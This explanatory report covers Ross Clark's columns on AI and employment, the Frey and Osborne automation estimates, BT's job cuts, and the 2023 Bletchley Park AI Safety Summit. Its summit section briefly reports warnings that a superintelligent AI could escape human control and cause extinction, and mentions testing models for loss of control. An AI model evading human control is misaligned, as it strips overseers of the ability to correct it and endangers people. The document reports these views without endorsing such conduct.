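# Ross Clark on AI, jobs and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

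## Ross Clark and the 2014 column on professional jobs

Ross Clark is a British journalist who has written for The Spectator, a conservative weekly magazine, for three decades as a leader writer and columnist. According to his publisher, Swift Press, he also writes regularly for The Times, the Telegraph and the Daily Mail. He writes mostly about British politics, tax, housing and energy, and little of his work is about artificial intelligence. In June 2014 he predicted that technology would eliminate white-collar jobs as it had eliminated manual ones. In May 2023 he welcomed a plan by the telecoms company BT to replace 10,000 jobs with AI.

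Clark approaches the subject as a free-marketeer. In the early 2000s he wrote a short weekly column, "Banned Wagon", about things that politicians wanted to forbid. In a *Banned wagon* on a Labour MP's campaign against carrying glasses and bottles in public, he asked how people would get their shopping home, and whether knives and forks would be next. By March 2003 *Banned Wagon* (2003) had widened to cover "world restrictions on freedom and free trade", and in November the column became The Spectator's *Globophobia* (2003), after a word for the fear and loathing of globalisation. A month later, in *Globophobia*, Clark (2003) attacked American tariffs of between 28 and 46 per cent on Chinese television sets.

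In 2013 he shared the Bastiat Prize with Lane Filler of the American newspaper Newsday. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, awards the prize for writing about individual liberty and free markets, and the two winners split $15,000 (Reason Foundation, 2013). Clark's books follow the same interests. *How to Label a Goat* (2006) is about regulation, *The Road to Southend Pier* (2007) about surveillance, and *Not Zero* (2023) about Britain's target for carbon emissions. The latest, *Britain is Bust* (Swift Press, 2026), argues that Britain must cut public spending now or the bond markets will force deeper cuts later. None of these books is about AI.

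Clark is a leader writer for The Spectator. A leading article, or leader, is an unsigned editorial that gives the publication's view, whoever drafted it, while a signed column gives the view of its author. Clark presumably drafts some of the magazine's leaders, but readers cannot tell which, and a leader writer may have to argue a line that the editor has already settled. A Spectator editorial on AI is therefore evidence of the magazine's position but not reliable evidence of Clark's.

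### The argument of the column

Clark's *Will Artificial Intelligence put my job at risk?* is a joking column of a few hundred words that also advertises a Spectator debate of the same name, with a notice at the end giving the date as Wednesday 18 June. The column is undated, but the year is certain. The Spectator's event listing, *Will Artificial Intelligence Put My Job At Risk?* (2014), dates the debate to 18 June 2014. A companion piece with the same notice, Bartlett's *Will Artificial Intelligence put my job at risk?* (2014), is dated 6 June 2014.

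Clark opens by saying he used to feel smug when plumbers and bricklayers complained of losing work to Eastern European migrants. He thought his own trade was safe because the migrants could replace a ballcock but could not write good English. AI takes that protection away. He imagines a salesman, or a sales robot, offering The Spectator's editor a machine that writes articles. The editor types in a subject, picks a length, chooses a viewpoint from a menu that runs from "standard Conservative viewpoint" to "Rod Liddle" (a fellow columnist), and presses "write". Clark expected the sales pitch "any day now", but no widely used product closely fit the description until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

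The joke contains the column's most general point, that a skill protects a worker only while rivals lack it. It makes little difference to the worker whether those rivals are migrants or machines. As usual, Clark draws no protectionist conclusion from this, and he does not call for a ban, tax or retraining scheme in the column.

Clark takes his evidence from medicine. He says Wired magazine had recently reported on AI that helps doctors diagnose difficult conditions by analysing symptoms and searching millions of records for similar cases. He gives no title, but the article was probably Hernandez (2014), *Artificial Intelligence Is Now Telling Doctors How to Treat You*. What appears to be another version of the same story, KFF Health News' *When Doctors Need Advice, It Might Not Come From A Fellow Human*, is much more cautious than Clark's summary. Its main case is Kavita Mariwalla, a Long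 Island dermatologist whose patient had a rare blistering disease. She needed help with treatment because the usual drug was unavailable. She searched a system that drew on data from 13 million patients, found another drug within seconds, and decided to use it partly because of her conversation with the patient. The system's recommendations mostly reflected what other doctors on it prescribed. Companies that built such tools avoided calling them diagnostic so that they could avoid the American medical regulator. Clark's claim that "a few keystrokes" now do what used to take years of medical training goes well beyond what this article describes.

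His conclusion about doctors is milder than that sentence. He says AI will not eliminate them but may well reduce their numbers. *Displacement* is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to a machine, whatever happens to total employment. *Technological unemployment* is lasting joblessness caused by machines doing work that people used to do. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who attributed it to labour-saving methods "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". A surplus doctor who moves into medical research has been displaced but is not technologically unemployed. Clark predicts displacement but leaves open whether the professionals who lose their posts will find other work, saying only that they face "an uncomfortable time".

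Even to show that the number of doctors will fall, Clark needs a premise about demand that he does not supply. Suppose software lets each doctor treat 25 per cent more patients. Hospitals would need 20 per cent fewer doctors if the number of patients stayed the same, but just as many as before if quicker and cheaper care brought in 25 per cent more patients. Medicine has queues, so it plausibly has a lot of unmet demand.

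Clark extends his argument from doctors to lawyers, accountants "and certainly bankers" in a single rhetorical question. He then generalises from history, arguing that technology has steadily eliminated blue-collar jobs over the past 200 years and will probably do the same to white-collar jobs over the next century.

The first half of Clark's comparison is too simple. Frey and Osborne argue from the economic history that nineteenth-century machines largely replaced skilled artisans and created factory work for people with less skill. Two men with hand tools needed 118 man-hours to make a plough. A mechanised factory needed only 3.75, but it employed 52 workers on 97 separate tasks. Manual work changed, and in many trades grew, long before it shrank. White-collar displacement, the second half of the comparison, had already begun by 2014, since computers had taken over much of the work of bookkeepers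 and telephone operators. Language Log's *AI panics* traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1950 that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor". The listing for the Spectator debate draws nearly the same comparison as Clark, which suggests that he was introducing the theme of the evening more than advancing a theory of his own.

He allows one exception, for people with "a stake in the technology itself". This most naturally means its owners, though he may also have meant the people who build the machines. If software does work that a lawyer used to charge for, part of the old fee goes to the software's owner and the client keeps the rest through a lower price. Some historical evidence supports the owner's share. Frey and Osborne cite an estimate that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while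 output per worker grew, and that wages kept pace only afterwards. The column doesn't mention the client's saving, which is odd because Clark won the Bastiat Prize. The prize is named after Frédéric Bastiat, the French economist who argued in 1850 that people spend the money a machine saves them on other things, and so give work to someone else. Clark left this argument out in 2014, though his 2023 column on BT depends on one like it.

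### The debate of 2014 and the 47 per cent

In the companion piece, Jamie Bartlett, who ran a social media research centre at the think tank Demos, wrote that AI "obviously creates jobs too". He thought technology tends to add high-skilled work at the expense of semi-skilled work, which is close to the reverse of Clark's prediction. He also expected a new party to campaign on jobs at risk and a government to be forced to legislate.

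Clark was not on the panel on 18 June. Watson recorded in *Spectator Event report* that Andrew Blake of Microsoft, the magazine's partner for the event, foresaw "something of a new industrial revolution". The journalist Bryan Appleyard dismissed the term AI as a marketing slogan but thought increasingly powerful computing threatened jobs. Nicola Smith of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, came closest to Clark's remark about having a stake. She said technology could bring employment gains, but there was no guarantee that the rewards would be shared fairly, and she wanted government to protect the workers who lost out.

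The argument was widely discussed in 2014. In March, Prospect magazine had covered *The Second Machine Age*, a new book in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that computing had reached an inflection point. The most quoted figure came from the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, who had estimated in September 2013 that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation.

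Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations and O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes the skills each one demands. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand, giving a 1 if they judged that computers could perform every task in the job, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then chose nine O\*NET measures of things that machines did badly, such as working with the hands in cramped spaces, having original ideas and persuading people. They fitted a statistical model to the nine measures and the 70 labels, and used it to give every occupation a score, *f*. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)) converted each score into a probability, so a score of zero means even odds. They counted anything above 0.7 as high risk. In 2010 those high-risk occupations employed 47 per cent of the workers in the data, or about 65 million people.

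They tested the model by training it on half of the hand labels and having it predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong.

The 47 per cent figure measures what a group of experts thought was technically feasible, and is not a forecast of 47 per cent unemployment. Frey and Osborne called the jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, and they left out future wages, regulation and the growth of new kinds of work.

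Their appendix rates most of the trades that Clark mentions.

| Trade in Clark's column | Nearest occupation in Frey and Osborne | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Physicians and surgeons | 0.0042 |
| Lawyer | Lawyers | 0.035 |
| Writer | Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Plumber | Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 0.35 |
| Bricklayer | Brickmasons and blockmasons | 0.82 |
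| Accountant | Accountants and auditors | 0.94 |
| Banker | Loan officers | 0.98 |

Frey and Osborne's study matches the column on accountants and loan officers but differs on doctors, lawyers and writers. "Banker" is a loose word, though, and the study put the risk for people who sell securities at only 0.016. Frey and Osborne found that risk fell as pay and education rose, so low-wage workers were most at risk in the near future. Their table would have given Clark no reason to feel less smug towards bricklayers.

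Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Frey and Osborne asked whether computers could do the whole of a job, while Clark asked whether fewer people would be needed to do it, and a profession can shrink a long way without disappearing. Frey and Osborne had also looked at the same sort of evidence as Clark. They describe cancer specialists in New York using IBM's Watson computer, but still put doctors near the bottom of the list. In law, they expected software to take over the research that paralegals do (0.94) and to make lawyers more productive, a possibility Clark doesn't consider when he moves quickly from doctors to lawyers. Doctors, lawyers, plumbers, accountants and loan officers were all among the 70 hand-labelled occupations, so their scores depend a good deal on what the researchers already believed.

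The deadline for the estimate has not passed, since the longer end of "a decade or two" runs to 2033. Later estimates varied widely. Prospect's *Robotisation* reported a range from 10 to 50 per cent, including the consultancy Deloitte's figure of 35 per cent for Britain. Much of that spread depends on whether a study rates whole occupations, as Frey and Osborne did, or the separate tasks within each job, which tends to give lower figures. An AI researcher writing in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, has since judged the 47 per cent a little ambitious but not far off, though this was an impression of where the technology is heading rather than a test of the number. The rise in total American employment since 2010 does not refute the estimate, because Frey and Osborne never counted new jobs.

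The ranking of occupations is easier to judge, and it looks poor at both ends. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social skills to resist automation the longest. Language models now write prose and software and hold conversations, while cashiers (0.97) and waiters (0.94) still number in the millions in the United States. Clark's joke at his own expense was a better guide to what software would learn to do than the 0.038 Frey and Osborne gave writers. Neither the joke nor the table helps determine whether professionals have lost work as a result.

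Clark did not campaign on the issue. Twenty columns he wrote for The Spectator between late 2014 and April 2015 cover subjects such as fracking, inheritance tax, zero-hours contracts and the general election, and none is about AI.

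## The 2023 column on BT's job cuts, and the evidence since

Clark returned to the subject nine years later, this time writing about a specific employer. In May 2023 BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, announced that it would cut up to 55,000 of its 130,000 jobs by the end of the decade, and that AI would replace about 10,000 of them. The full cut would be up to 42 per cent of the workforce, and the jobs replaced by AI would be about 18 per cent of the cut, or just under 8 per cent of the workforce. Most of the other jobs would go for more ordinary reasons, such as BT needing fewer engineers once it had finished laying its fibre network.

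In *BT replacing jobs with AI is nothing to be scared of*, Clark picked out the 10,000 jobs that BT planned to replace with AI because he expected them to cause the most comment. He had read ChatGPT's attempts at journalism and was less worried about his own trade than in 2014, writing that he was not "quaking in my boots just yet". He accepted that AI would take many jobs, but thought it would also create others, improve the telephone service and help overcome a British reluctance to invest.

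### The argument from past technologies

Clark begins by saying that people have worried for over two centuries about machines taking their jobs, including threshing machines, production lines, computers and the internet, but that "no technology yet invented has prevented employment reaching new highs".

This is true, but only as far as it goes. *Automation Anxiety* (Susskind, 2025), a lecture at Gresham College in London, finds that British unemployment has risen and fallen many times since 1760, but that technology has not caused persistent mass unemployment. But "new highs" is a weak test, because a growing population pushes up the number of jobs even when a smaller share of people work. If 60 per cent of adults have jobs, and the country then adds 10 per cent more adults and 5 per cent more jobs, employment reaches a record while the share of adults in work falls to about 57 per cent.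 Clark himself doesn't always trust the headline numbers. In *Britain needs more honesty about unemployment*, he says that an honest unemployment figure could be far higher without anyone losing a job, and that many graduates are not doing graduate-level work.

He also offers a mechanism, which is more useful than the record alone. If farms still needed large numbers of people to plough land and harvest turnips, he says, nobody would be available to develop computer games. As in Bastiat's argument, people spend what they save on food on other things, and the farm workers who are no longer needed make those things instead. The argument is still popular with free-marketeers. *Don't Panic* (Higgins, 2026), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute in Washington, opens with the same argument about farm work.

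The mechanism works only if people are the cheapest way to make the new thing. A threshing machine could only thresh, so whatever consumers wanted next, someone had to hire workers to produce it. AI can write software, answer calls and draft contracts, so a new industry could use it for much of its work from the start. Clark doesn't address this difference when he writes that "AI will be no different".

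Clark's 2023 example of where spare labour goes, developing computer games, has also aged badly. When he returned to the argument in The Spectator's *Has the AI jobs bloodbath finally arrived?* (2025), his main example of a job that AI was taking was coding, which many game developers do. He wrote that coders were reportedly losing work to the technology they had helped to create, and granted that AI is unusual in one respect, its "habit of consuming its own children".

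He still argued that if AI destroyed jobs on balance, it would be the first technology in history to do so. In *Thunder over Westminster*, a newsletter from the Resolution Foundation, a living-standards think tank, Curtice (2026) agrees that the savings from past automation moved into labour-intensive services, but notes that horses fared worse. Railways created much more work for horses, which carried goods and passengers to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 could have said that no technology yet invented had stopped the number of working horses from reaching new highs, but engines later became able to do nearly everything that a horse did.

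Comparative advantage gives Clark's defenders a better reply than the historical record does. The idea is that even a worker who is worse at everything should do whatever they are least bad at. For example, an hour of AI might produce £100 worth of legal work or £40 worth of tutoring, while an hour of a person's time produces £20 worth of either. AI is better at both, but if computing power is limited, each hour it spends on tutoring gives up £100 of legal work for £40 of lessons. The total output is therefore worth more if people do the tutoring.

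The argument depends on AI hours being "limited". If they become plentiful at £5 each, a school can buy £40 of tutoring for £5, and it will not pay a person more than £2.50 for £20 of the same tutoring. People would still have work, but at a wage that few could live on, so the argument is a much weaker guarantee of good pay than of jobs. It is strong while AI is scarce or leaves gaps that only people can fill, and it helps that customers sometimes prefer a human teacher or nurse.

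Clark then argues that AI will create kinds of employment "which do not yet even exist". Nobody can check this in advance, but that is a poor reason to dismiss it. Willetts, in *Worrying about the effect of AI on future jobs*, remembers the Treasury of the early 1980s, when every division had its own typing pool and Britain still had almost 250,000 coal miners. People asked where new jobs would come from, and he recalls no forecast that mentioned software engineers, personal trainers or drone operators. Critics who demand a list of the new jobs are asking too much. Willetts also recalls that unemployment hit 12 per cent, with more than three million people out of work.

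### Who bears the cost in the meantime

In the BT column, Clark says almost nothing about how long such changes take. He writes of technology "releasing workers from drudge jobs" so that they can take up employment elsewhere, as though the same people moved from the old jobs to the new ones, but often they don't. The shift from growing turnips to making computer games took generations, so the ploughmen themselves never got the new jobs.

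The standard example is the early industrial revolution, when wages lagged behind output. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* dates this lag, known as "Engels' Pause", to the three decades or so before the 1840s. A weaver who was 30 in 1810 would have been 60 by the time wages caught up. The Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, were mostly skilled workers who had served seven-year apprenticeships, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Susskind thinks they were wrong to fear a permanent shortage of jobs but had good reason to complain, because the pay and status of their work suffered. Clark's test of total employment would not measure these losses.

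In his column on honesty about unemployment, Clark says that the loss of a million jobs, as in the early 1980s, would be a human tragedy as well as an economic one. But he offers people who lose their jobs little besides a growing economy, and in late 2025 he complained that it had become "far too easy to claim out-of-work benefits". The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards shares his optimism about jobs but draws the opposite conclusion about benefits. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, she doubts that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans, but still wants the government to repair the safety net.

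His defenders can also point out that most people in the 1810s were not textile workers and gained from cheaper cloth. Transformer expects the same from, say, cheaper legal advice, so it thinks opposition to AI will fail. It also warns that the gap between losing old work and gaining new work could be longer this time, and perhaps never close.

### BT and its customers since 2023

Clark asks whether anyone would prefer the existing telephone network, with its long calls to distant call centres and an eventual visit from "a man in a blue overall", if AI could prevent the breakdowns. It's hard to disagree when he puts it like that, but it's less clear whether BT's customers have had this benefit.

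The company has cut the jobs. Allison Kirkby, who succeeded Philip Jansen as chief executive, told the Financial Times in June 2025 that, depending on what BT learned from AI, there might be "an opportunity for BT to be even smaller" by 2030. HR Grapevine's *AI might slim BT's workforce, but at what cost* puts the existing plan at 40,000 to 55,000 cuts, which would leave 75,000 to 90,000 people.

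BT's British workforce, including contractors, stood at 90,000 in November 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *12,000 Jobs Gone* (2026). It had fallen by 11,712, or 11 per cent, in a year. Williams (2026), in *BT sheds nearly another 8,000 jobs as cost-cutting helps boost earnings*, reports that almost 8,000 jobs had gone since the end of March, so the pace seems to have picked up. The true fall since 2023 is likely to be smaller than the apparent 40,000, which would already meet the low end of BT's target for cuts. The 2023 figure of 130,000 probably included staff abroad, and the 90,000 does not.

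None of these totals shows how many jobs AI replaced. BT's rival Virgin Media O2 plans to cut its staff costs by about 30 per cent, and Mobile News' *Virgin Media O2 announces £800m cost-cutting plan with major workforce reductions* lists the reasons as intense competition, a shrinking broadband market and rising costs. Telecoms companies would probably be cutting jobs in 2026 even without AI.

BT's pre-tax profit rose 12 per cent to £1.1 billion, helped by £312 million of annualised savings, Eastern Eye reported. Shareholders have therefore visibly gained. In Clark's argument, jobs elsewhere are supposed to come from people spending what automation has saved them. Shareholders spend money too, though not necessarily in Britain. Competition should eventually pass some of the savings to customers through lower prices, but higher profits don't show whether BT's phone service has improved.

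### What the employment figures show

Clark tested his own argument in October 2025, after Amazon and the delivery company UPS had each cut 14,000 jobs. He described the idea that AI is the industrial revolution of the white-collar classes, which he had himself put forward in 2014, as "received wisdom". He countered that "this is a remarkably dry bloodbath", citing American payroll figures that showed employment had risen by 1.466 million in 12 months.

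According to The Spectator column, private education and health services added 862,000 jobs, or 59 per cent of the net increase, while professional and business services lost 55,000 and manufacturing lost 78,000. This fits Clark's theory that labour moves to other industries, but it fits equally well with the gloomier theory that jobs are growing where AI cannot yet do the work. Clark partly concedes this when he says that Americans are not, "at least yet", using AI to educate their children or examine their knees. The total was also less certain than he suggested. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics had published a preliminary estimate that its payroll count for March 2025 was 911,000 too high.

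A month after the column, MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) reported that American employers had made over 150,000 layoffs in October, the most for any October in more than two decades, and had blamed AI for about 50,000 of them. Layoffs can be high while total employment grows, because other firms are hiring. Employers' explanations are also not very reliable, since "we are adopting AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people". Fortune (2025) called it an oversimplification to attribute Amazon's cuts, 4 per cent of its corporate staff, entirely or even mostly to AI.

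Comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't is more informative than looking at job totals. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A general slump would not produce these gaps by itself, but something else about the exposed jobs might, such as technology firms hiring too many people during the pandemic.

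So far, the losses are concentrated among beginners, and Clark's claim about total employment has held. Deloitte's *Is AI driving unemployment?* cites a similar result from the Yale Budget Lab, which found that the mix of American jobs was changing no faster than it did after the personal computer or the internet arrived. But those changes took decades, so three or four years is early to judge whether he was right.

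In Britain employment has been falling, and Clark blames the government. Rachel Reeves, the Labour chancellor, raised employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax, from April 2025. That October Clark noted that the number of payrolled employees had fallen by 115,000 over the year to the summer, and by the spring of 2026 he was writing that the tax had destroyed tens of thousands of jobs. Lynn had already made a similar argument about graduate vacancies in *Politicians, not ChatGPT, caused the recruitment slump*. The Spectator's *Don't blame AI for this jobs bloodbath* (2026) puts the loss at 171,000 in the year to November 2025 and adds new employment law as a cause.

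The tax is a serious explanation. The rate rose from 13.8 to 15 per cent, and the pay at which it starts fell from £9,100 to £5,000 a year. Before any relief for small firms, the bill for someone on £10,000 rose from about £124 to £750, an increase equal to 6 per cent of their wage. For someone on £40,000, the increase was about 2.5 per cent of their wage. The change should therefore have harmed low-paid and part-time work most. It cannot explain why young people in exposed office jobs have fallen behind in France and the United States, where the tax does not apply.

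The two causes also work together, because employers pay National Insurance on people and not on software. The Resolution Foundation reported in February 2026 that the number of young people neither working nor studying had risen again, and that a lack of jobs was an important reason.

### Productivity, investment and electricity

Clark ends the BT column by arguing that British businesses had invested too little in labour-saving technology over the previous decade and a half, which led to a slump in productivity growth. BT's cuts, he writes, "might just be an indication" that this was changing.

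John Van Reenen, an economist who has advised Reeves, calculates that output per worker rose by 2.4 per cent after Labour took office in the third quarter of 2024. That is 1.6 per cent a year, compared with less than 0.3 per cent a year in the previous decade. The figures appear in *The infantilism of an 'ungovernable' Britain*, a page from POID, a research programme at the London School of Economics. They fit what Clark wrote in 2023 better than his accusation in November 2025 that Reeves was dragging Britain into "a productivity doom loop".

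In City AM's *Are we facing an AI jobs apocalypse?*, the consultancy Oxford Economics argues that firms don't appear to be replacing workers with AI on a significant scale, because labour productivity ought to be increasing if they were. On Van Reenen's figures it is increasing, but AI may not be the main reason. Output per worker also rises when employers cut their least productive jobs. If nine people each produce £100 a day and a part-timer produces £40, the average is £94. If the part-timer is let go, the average rises to £100, though nobody is working any better. The National Insurance rise, which Clark dislikes, gave employers a reason to cut such jobs, so it may have contributed as much to the increase as AI, which he welcomes.

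In *The glaring flaw in Keir Starmer's AI plan* (The Spectator, February 2026), Clark argues that AI faces another obstacle in Britain, which lacks the electricity for the industry that Starmer, then prime minister, wanted to build. British power stations produce three-quarters as much electricity as they did in 2000, and imports supplied about a seventh of the country's electricity in 2024. The grid operator expects annual consumption to rise from 290 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 638 and 947 by 2050, which Clark attributes to electric transport and heating, before any allowance for AI.

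He overstates one comparison, saying that the 50 gigawatts a group of planned American data centres could draw is nearly twice Britain's average electricity consumption. Britain uses 290 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 33 gigawatts, so the ratio is about one and a half. The error doesn't affect the general point about supply.

It matters less for jobs than for Starmer's industrial ambitions. A company like BT can rent AI that runs in data centres abroad, so a shortage of British power holds back people who want to build data centres in Britain much more than firms that want to use AI. Data centres also employ few people once they are built. According to a University of Bath blog, many run on about 20 full-time staff, and a £10 billion project at Blyth in Northumberland is expected to create 1,200 construction jobs but only hundreds of long-term ones. If AI is to create as many jobs as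 Clark expects, most will have to come from the firms that use it, or from wherever their customers spend the savings.

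## The Bletchley Park summit, AI risk and regulation

In June 2023, a few weeks after BT announced its job cuts, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak visited Washington, and the government announced that Britain would host an international meeting on AI safety that autumn. Clark wrote about the plan the same day, mainly to ask whether AI deserved the fuss. The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Clark does not appear to have published anything under his own name about the summit's results, the warnings of extinction or how governments should regulate AI.

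### Clark's doubts in June 2023

In *Is AI all it's cracked up to be?*, Clark says Sunak would ideally have announced a trade deal, but settled for "something on AI" because President Biden didn't want trade deals with anyone. Clark mentions Sunak's hope that Britain would become the home of a global AI regulator, but doesn't say whether he likes the idea himself. An article in UnHerd (2023) that week was blunter, complaining that a country that had pioneered the computer now wanted to be a "bureaucratic overlord".

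Clark is more interested in whether AI makes money. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia had nearly tripled since the previous September, and he suspects a bubble, though he grants that the dotcom bubble formed around a technology that mattered. His main evidence is a survey of 1,800 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, published in December 2022. The share using AI in at least one business unit rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 58 per cent in 2019, then fell to 50 per cent. Only 32 per cent said AI had reduced their costs, and according to Clark 63 per cent said it had increased them.

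The survey was a weak guide to what came next, because McKinsey published it within weeks of ChatGPT's release and the companies were describing older systems. The 63 per cent figure also looks wrong. Added to the 32 per cent, it leaves only 5 per cent of businesses whose costs stayed the same, which is hard to believe when many had tried AI in only part of the company. McKinsey usually reports the share of firms whose costs fell beside the share whose revenue rose, so Clark may have mistaken a revenue figure for a cost figure. If he did, the survey was much more favourable to AI than he thought.

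The column is also in tension with the one on BT. In May Clark had hoped that automation would help end Britain's productivity slump, but in June he doubted that AI saved most businesses money. Both could be true if BT was unusual, but he doesn't try to reconcile them. By February 2026, in The Spectator, he was comparing AI's energy use with that of steel and shipbuilding. Heavy electricity use doesn't prove that AI is worth the money, but it doesn't suggest that businesses had tired of it either.

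Clark mentions the danger to humanity in only one clause, where he says many people worry that AI will take their jobs "or even finish off mankind". He neither endorses nor rejects that worry. His doubts about profits don't show whether it is justified, because a technology that disappoints its early customers can still become dangerous later.

### What Sunak wanted and what he got

The summit was about what the British government called *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Beforehand, PoliticsHome published the government's argument that countries had no shared understanding of the risks of these models or of what to do about them. The government hoped to start a conversation and did not expect to resolve every question.

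Sunak described the risks in much starker terms on 26 October. Heale (2023) reported in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* that Sunak spoke of humanity "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence, and of extinction. Both are *existential risks*, meaning risks of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Sunak also warned that AI could help people make chemical weapons, spread disinformation and abuse children.

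His remedy was mild by comparison. He announced an AI Safety Institute to study risks from bias to the most extreme, but rejected a "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That argument is fair for harms that a government can observe and then correct, such as disinformation, but less convincing for extinction, which no government could correct afterwards.

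At the summit itself, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they acknowledged that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. China was among them. A smaller group of Western governments then agreed with leading AI companies that states would test new models before release. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, lists the other results:

- a permanent AI Safety Institute in Britain, which would work with a new American one
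- an international advisory panel on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change
- a report on the state of the science, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in the chair
- further summits, starting in South Korea and France

The testing agreement was the most practical of these results, but it was voluntary. In *What has Sunak's AI summit achieved?*, Hardman pointed out that the government could not enforce it and so needed the companies' cooperation. In principle, a company that disliked a test result could release its model anyway. Hardman also noted that Sunak had wanted a single institute, but the Americans had set up their own. The Spectator Australia (2023) ran her piece on 3 November under the headline *Sunak's AI summit has achieved little on its own*.

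At the closing press conference, a questioner asked Sunak whether AI would take people's jobs. He called AI a "co-pilot" and said it could help the same official get through the backlog at benefits tribunals faster. This was about the most favourable example he could have picked, because a backlog means staff have more work than they can do. Once they clear it, the tribunals might need fewer staff. The Trades Union Congress, which had sent a speaker to The Spectator's debate in 2014, could not press him on this at Bletchley because the government had not invited it.

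That evening Sunak interviewed Elon Musk in London. In *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*, Henshall (2023) reports that Musk told him, "There will come a point where no job is needed." Musk said people could still work for personal satisfaction, but AI would "be able to do everything". Sunak replied that work gives people meaning and purpose, which is a reason to dislike the prediction but doesn't make it less likely to come true. Musk was in effect contradicting Clark's argument in his BT column that new jobs would keep appearing elsewhere. Musk gave no date, so nobody can yet test his prediction.

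### Arguments over the summit's value

Gill, who writes for the Institute for Government think tank, considers the summit a success, though its aims were narrow. He says that two weeks earlier, its results would have seemed at the upper end of what was plausible. But he finds the interview with Musk "oddly deferential" and thinks Britain's influence over AI might already have peaked.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made a stronger case for the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argued that without Bletchley there would have been no summit at all, because Britain had not outbid another country that would have run a better one. He compared AI with the early internet, whose designers did not expect people to use it to do serious harm. Governments and companies held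 no such meeting then, and the public still suffers cyberattacks as a result.

Martin reports that the delegates disagreed politely about what the danger was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued before the summit that people are deliberately building something cleverer than themselves and that this could end in extinction. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was much more relaxed. Martin does not defend the talk of extinction. He calls himself a "securo-pragmatist", by which he means that AI poses a series of separate and manageable problems. He thinks job losses, for example, need a completely different response from military AI.

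He fears that the most dramatic risk will draw effort away from the others. Governments once worried about a "cyber Pearl Harbor", he says, and neglected the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. This is a good warning about priorities, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is remote, because we can learn little about one feared catastrophe from a different one that never came. The priorities may also compete less than he suggests, since the same institute can test a model both for bias and for signs that people could lose control of it.

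Before the summit, Gill reported complaints about a narrow guest list and a doom-laden focus in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*. Afterwards, a Lowy Institute article, *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, dismissed the outcome as "a jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". That is fair to the declaration, which even Martin found thin on detail, but it undervalues the AI Safety Institute and the Bengio report, which gave governments a way to find out more.

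### Clark's record on regulation

Clark has written a great deal about other kinds of regulation. In *Britain is becoming Brussels on Thames* (May 2023), he complained that Britain had left the European Union to become a deregulated, low-tax, business-friendly country but was instead copying Brussels, "only more so". The same month he attacked a government plan for voluntary caps on food prices. In 2024 he objected to new planning rules for holiday lets and praised Britain for resisting a World Health Organisation "power grab" over vaccines. That October he criticised Labour's Employment Rights Bill.

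Clark supports some regulation. In December 2023 he wrote that his "first instinct" was to attack any think tank that wanted to ban things, but that in the case of wood-burning stoves he would support health warnings and a ban on lighting them on days of high pollution. He had also urged the Conservatives to reform renting and leasehold, a form of ownership in which someone else owns the land.

This suggests that Clark would probably dislike a licensing system for AI models, and a global regulator even more. The inference is weak, because the exception for stoves suggests that he accepts restrictions when an activity harms people who never agreed to it, and people who fear existential risk make this argument about AI. His view of regulation would therefore depend on how dangerous he thinks AI is, which can't be inferred from his columns about holiday lets.

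### Other writers in The Spectator

The magazine's other contributors disagree about AI risk, so none of their views can be assumed to be Clark's. Sean Thomas called the Bletchley summit "a sincere and valuable attempt" at global governance. In another piece, he complained that almost nobody had heard of P(doom), the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe.

Toby Young, a Conservative peer, takes the opposite view in *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (The Spectator Australia, 2026). He was responding to *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who warns that AI will come to see people much as people see chimpanzees. Young doubts that systems based on language models will ever be more than very good at specific tasks. He also thinks the alarm suits members of an educated elite, who would get jobs on the resulting committees. In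 his view, AI companies have enough reason to be careful, because a rogue chatbot would destroy their business.

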